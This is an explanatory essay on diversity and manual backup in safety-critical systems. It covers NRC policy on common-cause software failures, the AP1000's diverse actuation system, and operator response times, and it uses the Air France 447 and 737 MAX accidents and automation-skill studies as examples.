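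Joseph raised a different point about what counts as a failure. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and does not pass on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system had not done its job. Which definition is better depends on whether the system has a safe state. The vessel's heater could switch off whenever the voter finds no majority, but an aircraft's flight controls need an answer.

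On independence, the evidence favours the original experiment, and Kelly belonged to the NASA group that confirmed it. The objection that the programmers were students is harder to settle. Ashmore and colleagues note that the main studies used programs by students or hobbyists, and none used software from a rigorous aircraft development process. Professionals might make fewer shared errors, or they might make more because their training is similar. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They said that nobody should rely on multiple versions for extreme reliability without better evidence, but they did not say that engineers should never use them.

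Such evidence would be very hard to obtain. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at failure rates as low as aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. With that assumption, a manufacturer could meet the target by showing that each of two versions fails once in about 32,000 hours and multiplying the two rates. Without it, demonstrating the target directly with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a joint failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand pairs of computers running continuously.

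The cost of writing several versions of a program has also discouraged their use. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and how people have started generating many versions from one specification. These versions may not be independent, because programs from one model may share its errors.

### US policy on digital protection systems

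NRC staff began receiving applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s, when the 1971 design criteria left open how much diversity was enough. In July 1993 the commissioners set the staff's position on this question in a memorandum known as the SRM to SECY-93-087.

NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* requires the applicant to assess the system's defence in depth and diversity, and to analyse each postulated common failure together with each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the common failure could disable a safety function, the design must include a different means of performing that function or another function that serves instead. The applicant also has to document why the same fault is unlikely to disable the alternative.

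For the vessel, an analyst might assume that the heater sticks on and that all three logic units fail together. If nothing else keeps the liquid below 120 °C, the owner has to add a device that does, such as a mechanical thermostat that cuts the heater's power. Under the 1993 position, this device does not need to be safety grade if it is good enough to work in the accident conditions. The position also requires manual controls that are independent of the safety computers.

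The commissioners classed common-cause software failures, in which a program fails in every channel at once, as beyond the design basis, which is the set of events that safety equipment must handle under cautious assumptions. Applicants could therefore use more realistic "best-estimate" methods to analyze them. As a result, these failures get a less cautious analysis than the failure of a single pump, even though they could do more damage.

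Preckshot (1994), in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, set out a procedure for these analyses. The analyst first divides the equipment into "blocks". A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be assumed not to spread to other equipment. The analyst then supposes that blocks fail together from a common cause and checks what still works in four lines of defence: normal control, reactor shutdown, emergency equipment, and monitoring by operators.

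#### The 2023 revision

In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to accept arguments based on risk. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, explained that the 1993 policy had worked but did not let the staff use risk to decide whether the most safety-significant equipment needed a diverse automatic backup. He proposed changing it because digital design methods and risk analysis had matured. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023. Veil (2023) issued the new text to the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

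| | 1993 position | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Method of analysis | Best-estimate | Best-estimate, risk-informed or both |
| Effort required | Not graded by risk | In proportion to the system's importance to risk |
| If a common failure could disable a safety function | The design must include a different means | The applicant must show that the failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or not significant to risk |
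| When a different means remains compulsory | Always, in such a case | When the failure is significant to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate |

According to Dorman, there was not enough experience to quantify the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. Even under the revision, the staff would therefore not approve a numerical argument that better design techniques had made such a failure rare in highly safety-significant equipment. Applicants can instead use a deliberately pessimistic "bounding" probability and calculate how much the failure would add to the plant's risk.

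Suppose the vessel's owner uses a bounding value of one common software failure in 100 demands. If the software is needed only for a pipe break expected once in 10,000 years, the break and the software failure would coincide at most once in a million years, and the owner might not need a different backup. If the software has to act once in ten years, it could fail as often as once in 1,000 years. The owner could not remove the problem by claiming that careful programming had cut the probability to one in 100,000.

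With this limit, the argument does not use the least certain number, but the result still depends on choosing a pessimistic enough value. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022), considered the approach reasonable. It also listed failures that software introduces, including processors that lock up silently and programs that do not finish all their safety tasks within a timing cycle. Because these faults can occur in every channel, the committee wanted designs to retain redundancy, independence and diversity.

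### The second protection system in the AP1000

The AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor from the US company Westinghouse, backs up its main protection system by a different means. The main system has four divisions and normally needs two of four channels to agree. In case all four divisions fail together, the plant has a separate "diverse actuation system". Ewald, Stiffler and Peasley (2010) explain in *AP1000 Instrumentation and Control Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Report* that Westinghouse included it to reduce the risk of a severe accident if a plant fault coincides with a common failure of the main system.

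The *AP1000 Design Control Document* specifies how the two systems must differ:

- The diverse system has its own temperature and water-level sensors, separate from those of the main protection system and the control system.
- Its processor boards, input and output modules, and displays are of different types.
- Its software uses different algorithms, logic, program structure and operating system.
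- It draws electricity from separate uninterruptible supplies.

The diverse system shuts the reactor down if it detects low water in a steam generator, low water in the pressuriser, or high temperature in the coolant leaving the reactor. The main system has 19 types of automatic shutdown signal, including several based on the intensity of the chain reaction. The diverse system has no signals based on that intensity, so after a sudden rise in power it would not act until the coolant heated up or the water level changed. However, it has fewer functions that could contain mistakes. It also uses different measurements, so an input that causes an error in the main program need not cause one in the backup. The students' 27 programs lacked this advantage because they were all written to the same specification and used the same inputs.

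The two systems also stop the reactor by opening different breakers. The main system opens the reactor trip breakers. The diverse system opens breakers on the motor-generator sets that power the mechanisms holding up the control rods, and the rods fall when that power stops. A second set of breakers like this would have bypassed the two trip breakers that stuck at Salem in 1983. After stopping the reactor, the diverse system can start emergency heat removal, release water from tanks into the reactor's cooling circuit, and begin cooling the containment building.

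To check that the diverse system can work alone, engineers disconnect the main protection system's power, send real or simulated signals to the diverse system, and confirm that the right breakers open. This test cannot rule out that the two design teams shared a misunderstanding of how the reactor behaves.

Some designs separate the systems less completely. In China's ACPR1000 reactor, the diverse system shares sensors and actuators with the main one because of cost and feasibility, according to *The Implementation of Diverse Actuation System in ACPR1000 Nuclear Power Plants* (2021). The diverse system can still protect against a software fault in the main system, but a fault common to the shared sensors could give both systems wrong readings.

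### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Airliners cannot rely on a simple shutdown system, so their designers build diversity into the flight computers. Ashmore and colleagues describe the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988 with two types of flight control computer from different manufacturers. Each type has a control channel and a checking channel that run different software, making four programs in all. A single computer can fly the aircraft. On one flight, an air-conditioning failure and a batch of parts that could not withstand the heat disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over. The shared cause was in the hardware, so the incident is little evidence about software faults. Airbus treated the four programs as an extra precaution and did not relax its quality standards for any of them.

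Boeing's 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes that use different processors and compilers. Separate teams wrote the software for the lanes, all in the programming language Ada. On an earlier project that led to the 777's system, separate teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence permanently lost. The questions were necessary, because a team that misunderstands the requirements writes a faulty program. But if every team receives the same wrong answer, every version contains the mistake, and voting among them does not detect it.

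## What operators need in order to act without automation

When every version of a program contains the same mistake, an operator with a manual switch may be the only backup. The operator can help only if the switch and displays work without the program. US rules have required manual controls for reactor protection since the early 1970s, and the NRC has since added requirements for plants that use protection computers.

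### Buttons, wires and displays

IEEE 279, a 1971 standard for reactor protection systems, required that operators be able to start each protective action, such as reactor shutdown, manually at the level of the whole system. It also required that no single failure prevent the action and that the manual controls depend on as little equipment as possible.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.62, which the Atomic Energy Commission issued in October 1973 and the NRC later took over, one control should do everything that the automatic signal does, including starting supporting systems, positioning valves and following the right sequence. Once started, the action should run to completion. Some had argued that a separate switch for each component would satisfy the standard, because it needed the least equipment, but the Commission disagreed. An operator at the heated vessel who presses a switch that starts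 only pump A may find that its valve is still closed.

Under the guide, manual and automatic controls should also share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final devices, such as the pump and its starter. The two may share the logic that sequences the steps, but only if the operator can start each component individually from the control room.

Reactors with construction permits issued after 13 May 1999 must meet a later standard, IEEE 603. The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the 1973 guide, sets out what that standard requires. Operators must be able to start every automatic protective action from the control room, one division at a time. They also need controls for any protective action the designer chose not to automate, and for keeping the plant safe after the protective actions are complete. They must be able to see the relevant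 displays from the controls, and the displays should be hard to misread. The single failure criterion applies to the manual controls too, so the vessel's two start buttons would fail it if both depended on one fuse.

These requirements leave a gap because the single failure criterion does not cover a software fault that stops every division. A designer could give each division its own start button and still route every button through the same type of computer. The draft therefore calls for the manual controls to connect to the safety equipment after the computers' outputs. The NRC (2010) announced the final revision.

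The fourth point of the US policy on digital protection systems, in the text Veil issued in 2023, requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the protection computers and diverse from them. They must cover the "critical safety functions", which for today's water-cooled reactors include controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, and isolating and preserving the containment.

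The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance for the agency's reviewers, states that these diverse controls need not be safety grade, unlike the controls that IEEE 603 requires. They need not be hardwired either. In 1993 the agency's staff wanted a firm rule that they "shall be hardwired", but the commissioners accepted this wording only as general guidance, according to the NRC. A wire from a button to a pump starter contains no software, so its independence is easy to justify. A designer who uses a small digital device instead must show that it is unlikely to share the main computers' faults.

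Criterion 19 of the 1971 design criteria requires shutdown equipment outside the control room in case fire or smoke drives the operators out. A second panel would be of little use if its cables ran through the burning room. The criterion also requires enough shielding and other protection for people to stay in the control room during an accident without receiving a whole-body dose above 5 rem, the US annual limit for a radiation worker.

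### Five things the vessel's operator needs

Suppose the vessel's three logic units lock up together while the liquid is at 85 °C. A fault in the control system then overheats the liquid. The automatic trip at 100 °C does not happen, so the operator has to start an emergency pump.

The operator first needs a measurement that does not pass through the failed computers. A panel display that takes its number from the logic units still reads 85 °C, so the operator has no reason to act. A separate thermometer with its own alarm solves this if it has power. At Fukushima Daiichi, operators had to connect car batteries to some instruments before they could read the reactor's water level. The operator also needs to see whether the action worked. A lamp that lights when somebody presses the start button does not show that water is flowing, just as the lamp at Three Mile Island did not show that the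 relief valve had closed.

Second, the command has to reach the pump. If the start button only sends a request to the logic units, which pass it on when they detect a high temperature, the frozen units will never pass it on. The button has to be wired to the pump's starter downstream of those units. Even then, a faulty logic unit might keep sending a "stop" signal to the same starter. Many plants have a priority module, a device that selects which of several conflicting commands takes effect. The designer has to make sure that the module gives the manual start precedence here and does not share the computers' fault.

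Third, operators need enough time to act. If the liquid passes 120 °C in six minutes and the operator needs ten to start the pump, the operator cannot save the vessel, even with perfect displays and controls.

Fourth, operators need a written procedure. Without one, they have to work out which pump to use and how far to open its valve during the emergency. Too much cold water could crack the hot steel, so even an operator who diagnoses the problem correctly could cause a new one. Under the NRC guidance, the plant's owner must approve procedures for the manual actions that serve as the diverse backup.

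Finally, the operator needs training and practice. Suppose the pump's starter engages only if the operator holds the button down for three seconds. Someone who has read the procedure but never started the pump by hand may tap the button, see nothing happen and conclude the pump is broken. The NRC guidance requires training, but skills can fade if people seldom use them.

The safety analysis may rely on any of these manual actions as the diverse means of coping with a software failure. Engineers call such an action a credited manual action. If the operator must leave the control room to perform it, the equipment must be accessible and working in the conditions the accident creates, so a hand valve in a room full of steam would not qualify.

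A software fault can also prevent operators from acting even when the protection system still works. If one fault could silence all the control room's alarms, NRC reviewers accept a risk calculation that assumes operators take none of the actions that depend on those alarms. If other indicators would still alert the operators, the applicant can instead recalculate the chance of human error. The fault does not count as significant to risk if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release by less than one in ten million per year.

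### Estimating the time

To credit a manual action, an analyst compares the time available with the time required. The physics of the plant determines the time available. The time required depends on how long people take to notice the problem, understand it, reach the equipment and operate it.

Suppose the vessel's separate alarm sounds at 100 °C and the liquid warms by 0.4 °C a minute. The liquid would reach 120 °C after 50 minutes. It keeps warming for ten minutes after the cooling-water pump starts, so the operator has 40 minutes to get the pump running.

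Suppose also that the only start switch independent of the computers is in the pump house. With invented but plausible figures, the estimate looks like this:

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and check it against another reading | 3 | 3 |
| Work out that the automatic cooling has failed, and find the procedure | 12 | 15 |
| Walk to the pump house | 8 | 23 |
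| Open the valve, start the pump and confirm the flow | 5 | 28 |
| Time left over | 12 | 40 |

Small errors in the estimate can use up a margin of 12 minutes. If the liquid warms by 0.5 °C a minute, it reaches 120 °C in 40 minutes, so the pump must start within 30, which leaves a margin of only two minutes. If the heating rate is right but diagnosis takes twice as long as expected, there is no margin.

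Diagnosis time is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what else is happening. The walk to the pump house takes about eight minutes on most days, but diagnosis may take two minutes if the operator sees one clear alarm, or half an hour if there are 50 alarms and two conflicting temperature readings.

The NRC published draft guidance on crediting manual actions in November 2009 and received 12 comments from an industry stakeholder and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Some asked for more help with uncertainty in the time available and the time required, and the staff changed the draft in response. *CCF Criteria Summary*, an unsigned table in the agency's public files that is not an agency rule, proposes a more detailed justification for any margin under 30 minutes, which would include the vessel's 12-minute margin.

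Operators can sometimes gain time by acting before the dangerous event. The NRC guidance gives the example of a large pipe that leaks before it breaks. The break might leave too little time for a manual response, but operators who detect the leak can shut the plant down first. To rely on this, the applicant has to show that the pipe would leak early enough and that the instruments would detect the leak.

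### Testing the estimate with real crews

A simulator trial measures response times that the analyst would otherwise have to guess. The trainers program the failure into a copy of the control room and do not tell the crew what is coming. They record when the crew notices the first sign, names the problem, opens the right procedure and gives the command. Tasks outside the control room need a separate timed walk-through that includes steps such as finding a key or putting on protective clothing.

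Suppose ten crews try the vessel's emergency, and their total times are 22, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 29, 31, 35 and 43 minutes. The average of 29 minutes is close to the estimate, but the slowest crew would have lost the vessel. The analyst should find out why that crew was slow. If that crew misread a display that any crew might misread, a better display would help more than giving them extra training.

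Even ten successes would be weak evidence of high reliability, because crews that failed one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Rare pump failures are also hard to measure, but a technician can test a pump hundreds of times, whereas a plant may have only five or six crews, who learn from each attempt. Trials are therefore useful for finding impossible or badly designed tasks, but much less useful for showing that people fail only once in 1,000 attempts.

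The NRC's report on manual actions during fires, NUREG-1852, requires an action to be both feasible and reliable. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varied conditions. The report also calls for "time-authenticated demonstrations", in which people carry out the real steps as far as possible. In a demonstration at the vessel, the operator would walk to the pump house and put a hand on the valve, but the trainers might not let cold water into the hot vessel.

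### The first 30 minutes

Many designers leave the first minutes to automation to avoid close calculations of operator response time. Under the NRC's 2008 draft, operators should normally have 30 minutes to analyse a problem and respond by hand, unless the designer justified another figure. German rules have long required automatic systems to control design-basis accidents for the first 30 minutes without manual action. The UK regulator's draft principles use a similar period for power reactors.

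The 30-minute figure is a round number, not one derived from a law of human performance. It gives operators time to gather information, discuss it and correct a first mistake. It also spares regulators from judging whether a crew can diagnose a particular accident in seven minutes or nine.

The rule can give a different answer from the step-by-step estimate. Suppose a cautious analyst assumes that the vessel's operator diagnoses the problem within the first 30 minutes but leaves for the pump house only at minute 30. Walking there and starting the pump take another 13 minutes, so the water arrives at minute 43, three minutes too late. The estimate of 28 minutes would have let the owner rely on the operator. Under the stricter assumption, the owner needs either another automatic device or a start switch in the control room, which would eliminate the eight-minute walk.

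The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 also helps designers decide whether a person can perform an action or a machine must. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, describes it as specifying the time requirements an operator action must meet before the safety analysis may rely on it. The standard also covers the instruments, controls and alarms that support the operator, and design changes that could remove the need for automation. At the vessel, for example, a larger volume of liquid would heat more slowly, which might give the operator enough time to act in place of an automatic device.

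Owners of existing plants sometimes want to replace an automatic action with a manual one, perhaps because the automatic equipment is old or unreliable. The NRC examines the human performance aspects of such changes if they could be significant to safety. An analyst who considers a change alone may miss that the same two operators already have to perform three other tasks in the same ten minutes.

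### Why people get controls that nobody relies on

Regulators do not let designers rely on operator action in the first half hour when they analyze safety. They still require that operators have a full set of controls throughout that period, so that operators can respond to events that the analysis left out or got wrong.

Automation handles known, fast events better than operators do. A protection system can compare three thermometers many times a second and start a pump without getting tired or confused, but it responds only to the conditions its designers programmed. An operator who hears water running in the wrong room, or sees that two instruments cannot both be right, can respond to a situation the designers did not anticipate.

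Two US accidents show the value of controls that an analyst might not have credited. At Salem in 1983, the automatic signal failed to open the trip breakers, and the operator used a manual switch to shut the reactor down in less than a minute. A designer following a 30-minute rule could not have relied on such a quick response. During the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, operators cooled the fuel with pumps that were not part of the emergency systems.

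Operators who are free to intervene can also do harm. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators cut the flow. A system that runs each protective action to completion makes this harder, but it must still allow some intervention because the automation may be wrong. The NRC's 2008 draft accepted deliberate intervention when a procedure directs it, such as after operators have verified that a protective action started without cause. Operators need adequate instruments to verify this, and those at Three Mile Island had no direct measurement of the water level in the reactor.

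A designer can reduce this danger by making some manual actions easier than others. At the vessel, one button might start the emergency cooling, while stopping it early requires two people and a reading from a second thermometer. If the cooling has started needlessly, the delay from the extra check does little harm, because the cold water is a nuisance but seldom an emergency. The same design would be bad for a system that is dangerous to start by mistake, such as a valve that can empty the vessel.

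### Reactors that need no operator action

Some designers have tried to remove people from accident response. Their reactors use gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure to move cooling water, so they need fewer pumps and less electricity after an accident. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to keep its core cooled for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action or alternating-current power. After that, people have to replenish the water that cools the containment. NuScale's designers went further and claimed that their small reactors could stay safe without operators, added water or outside power.

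This approach has advantages. An analysis that credits no human action does not depend on an uncertain estimate of how long operators need to diagnose the accident. Operators have less reason to interfere in the first hours, and a slow accident leaves them time to ask specialists for help.

But the claim that a plant needs "no operator action" covers only the accidents in its safety analysis. Gravity can deliver water only if the right valves open, and there was a long dispute over whether one of NuScale's block valves might fail. An earthquake could also damage a pipe that the analyst assumed would be intact. The case for manual controls rests on such events, so showing that the plant stays safe without operators in the analyzed accidents does not fully answer it.

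The AP1000 has manual controls despite its passive cooling. Switches in the control room connect directly to the final safety equipment, bypassing the main protection computers and the automatic logic of the diverse actuation system, so operators can still act if both fail.

Since 2023, US policy has let developers propose a different approach to the required displays and controls, such as putting the controls outside the main control room, if the plant's design gives an equal level of safety. NRC guidance still generally expects manual actions to be feasible and reliable, staff to have procedures and training, and the equipment to be independent of the failed computers. A developer who does not meet these criteria has to show that the plant is as safe as one whose operators can start and monitor the critical functions.

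A control also needs somebody to use it, so staffing rules matter too. Under Part 50, a plant with one running reactor normally needs at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. For NuScale's original design, the NRC accepted a minimum of six licensed operators for up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The version of Part 53 that the agency proposed in 2024 would have allowed plants that need no human action in an accident to use operators with a general licence. The plant's owner would train and examine them, and the NRC would not license them individually.

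A smaller crew costs less but can take longer to complete a manual action. With two people on shift at the vessel, one can watch the temperature while the other walks to the pump house. A person working alone has to leave the panel for about 21 minutes and may not know whether the liquid has started to cool until they return.

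## How well people take over when automation fails

Safety analyses that credit a manual action generally assume that a trained person will still have the necessary skills when the action is needed. But someone who has worked with reliable automation for years has had little chance to use those skills. Three airliner crashes and several studies of pilots and doctors suggest that people retain some skills better than others.

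### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the problems with its human operators worse. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and lose the routine work that gave them practice.

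An operator who has adjusted the vessel's heater by hand for ten years knows how slowly the liquid responds and makes a few small changes. After five years of watching the controller do it, the same person may turn the heater down too far, then up too far, and set the temperature swinging. The operator then cannot easily tell whether a fault or their own recent adjustments caused the swings. Bainbridge reasoned that people need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong.

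Operators who take over also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time and has to act on whatever the panel shows.

Watching the automation closely is a poor substitute for running the plant. Vigilance studies found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

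A good controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the vessel's circulating pump slowly clogs and carries away less heat. The controller turns the heater down to compensate, so the panel still reads 80 °C. Once the heater reaches zero, the controller can no longer compensate and the temperature starts to climb. The operator takes over a vessel whose pump has been clogging for hours, though the temperature looked normal until a minute ago. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual control actions like this and to fail in an obvious way.

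Her paper explains why takeovers should be difficult but does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Most of the people who learned by hand have since retired.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. The French accident investigation bureau, in BEA's *Final Report* (2012), traced the crash to a sequence that began with those probes:

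1. Ice crystals blocked the probes, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing with each other. Three probes gave no protection because the same ice affected all of them.
2. The autopilot disconnected. The flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall.
3. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.
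4. Neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, which gives pilots a nose angle and engine power to hold until the readings return.
5. The aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot mostly kept it raised.
6. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three pilots identified the stall in time to recover, and the aircraft hit the water less than three minutes later.

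The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute, but by then the crew's own actions had caused a more serious problem. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the aircraft was flying so slowly that the computers rejected the measurements, and started again when the copilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the warning.

The copilots had no high-altitude practice in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed. According to the investigators, the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure. Judged by the criteria for manual backup, the crew had a procedure, working controls and just enough time, but lacked practice and a display that pointed to the cause.

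### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the angle at which the wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

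*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes what followed. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

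#### Three flights with a false reading

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and it happened again. After a break of almost two minutes with the flaps out, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

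A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain noticed that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down and used the cutout switches. He turned them back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he switched them off again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false sensor reading and instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and flight recorder data suggest they used them.

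By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. The recorder shows two short electric adjustments about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died. The crew had apparently begun the right procedure, but the aircraft was already hard to control when they did.

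#### How the hazard classification allowed a single sensor

Section 25.1309 bars any single failure from causing a catastrophe, but it did not rule out Boeing's single sensor, because Boeing did not classify an unintended MCAS movement as catastrophic. Boeing classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", two grades lower. A major failure reduces the crew's control or adds to their work, and the rule allows a single fault to cause one if the fault is rare enough.

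The hazard classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the nose dropping, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the nose kept dropping. If pilots do all this, a false reading causes extra work at worst, so the hazard is only major and the design can use one sensor. If they do not, the false reading can destroy the aircraft.

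By convention, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Roughly, then, if MCAS malfunctioned at the limit for major failures, this argument required pilots to keep control in all but one of every 10,000 malfunctions to stay within the catastrophic limit. Two of the three crews described above lost the aircraft. Simulator trials with a few dozen crews are far too small to demonstrate reliability close to the required level.

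Boeing tested its assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the test was easier than the real failure. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the false sensor reading that would trigger it. The test pilots therefore saw the nose drop without the shaking control column or the alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. On the real flights, the false reading caused all of these at once. The captain who saved his aircraft worked through three checklists.

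Boeing was following accepted practice in its assumptions about how pilots would respond. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. It quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect. Nuclear designers, by comparison, often allow operators 30 minutes to respond.

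Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, said that crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would. He noted that the NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers might have used similar assumptions for other aircraft. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can set off when they predict how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking these predictions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

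The sensor was one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their view that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident.

Boeing stated that the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome its movement with the control column. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay inactive when they disagree because the pilots can fly without it. The new design still relies on pilots to fly the aircraft, but no longer requires them to diagnose a false sensor reading within seconds.

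### What airline pilots forget

Accidents show that some crews fail to take over well, but not how common this is. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each pilot flew parts of a route with different amounts of automation, while the researchers counted errors large enough to matter on a real flight.

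The pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, they missed 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 when flying by hand without automated guidance. With so few errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying with all these systems off, so the skill had apparently lasted without much use.

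The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. The researchers switched off the navigation computer and asked the pilots to use older radio equipment. Nearly all could operate it, but six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having disabled the system that would normally announce them:

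| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447, but 14 of the pilots did better than that crew by lowering the nose when they first felt the stall warning. Only five added engine power. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13 before they resolved the problem. Almost everybody noticed the fault and eventually identified it, but controlling the aircraft in the meantime was difficult.

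Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who mentally follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. Their data also fit the explanation that people who concentrate less perform worse with or without automation.

The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation, and these pilots had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers. It therefore cannot show how much of the weakness came from automation. The copilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out problems, so real crews might make fewer errors. The contrast between the two types of skill is better supported because it matches a 1971 study in which people trained to fly on instruments kept their physical skills after four months without flying but forgot much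 of the procedure.

### Whether more automation makes takeover harder

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a low degree, a system might only highlight important readings. At higher degrees, it diagnoses the problem, chooses an action or carries it out. The analysts ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A value of 1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

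More automation helped people with routine work (average 0.51) but made them worse at working by hand after the automation had broken down (average −0.34). Their awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall as automation increased (average −0.29).

The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action. In these, the average rose to 0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for work after a breakdown, although not all six tested a breakdown. At the vessel, an operator whose screen forecasts the temperature still decides when to start a pump, but one whose screen displays "start pump A now" no longer makes that decision or gets practice in making it.

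These figures come from rankings, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size, and the vessel's owner cannot use them to estimate how many more operators would respond too late. Most of the experiments used students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Reactor operators have years of training and several colleagues to consult, but they also run a far more complicated plant. The experiments give a designer reason to test takeover whenever a system starts selecting actions, but they are not a substitute for testing that system.

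### Doctors who lose their AI assistant

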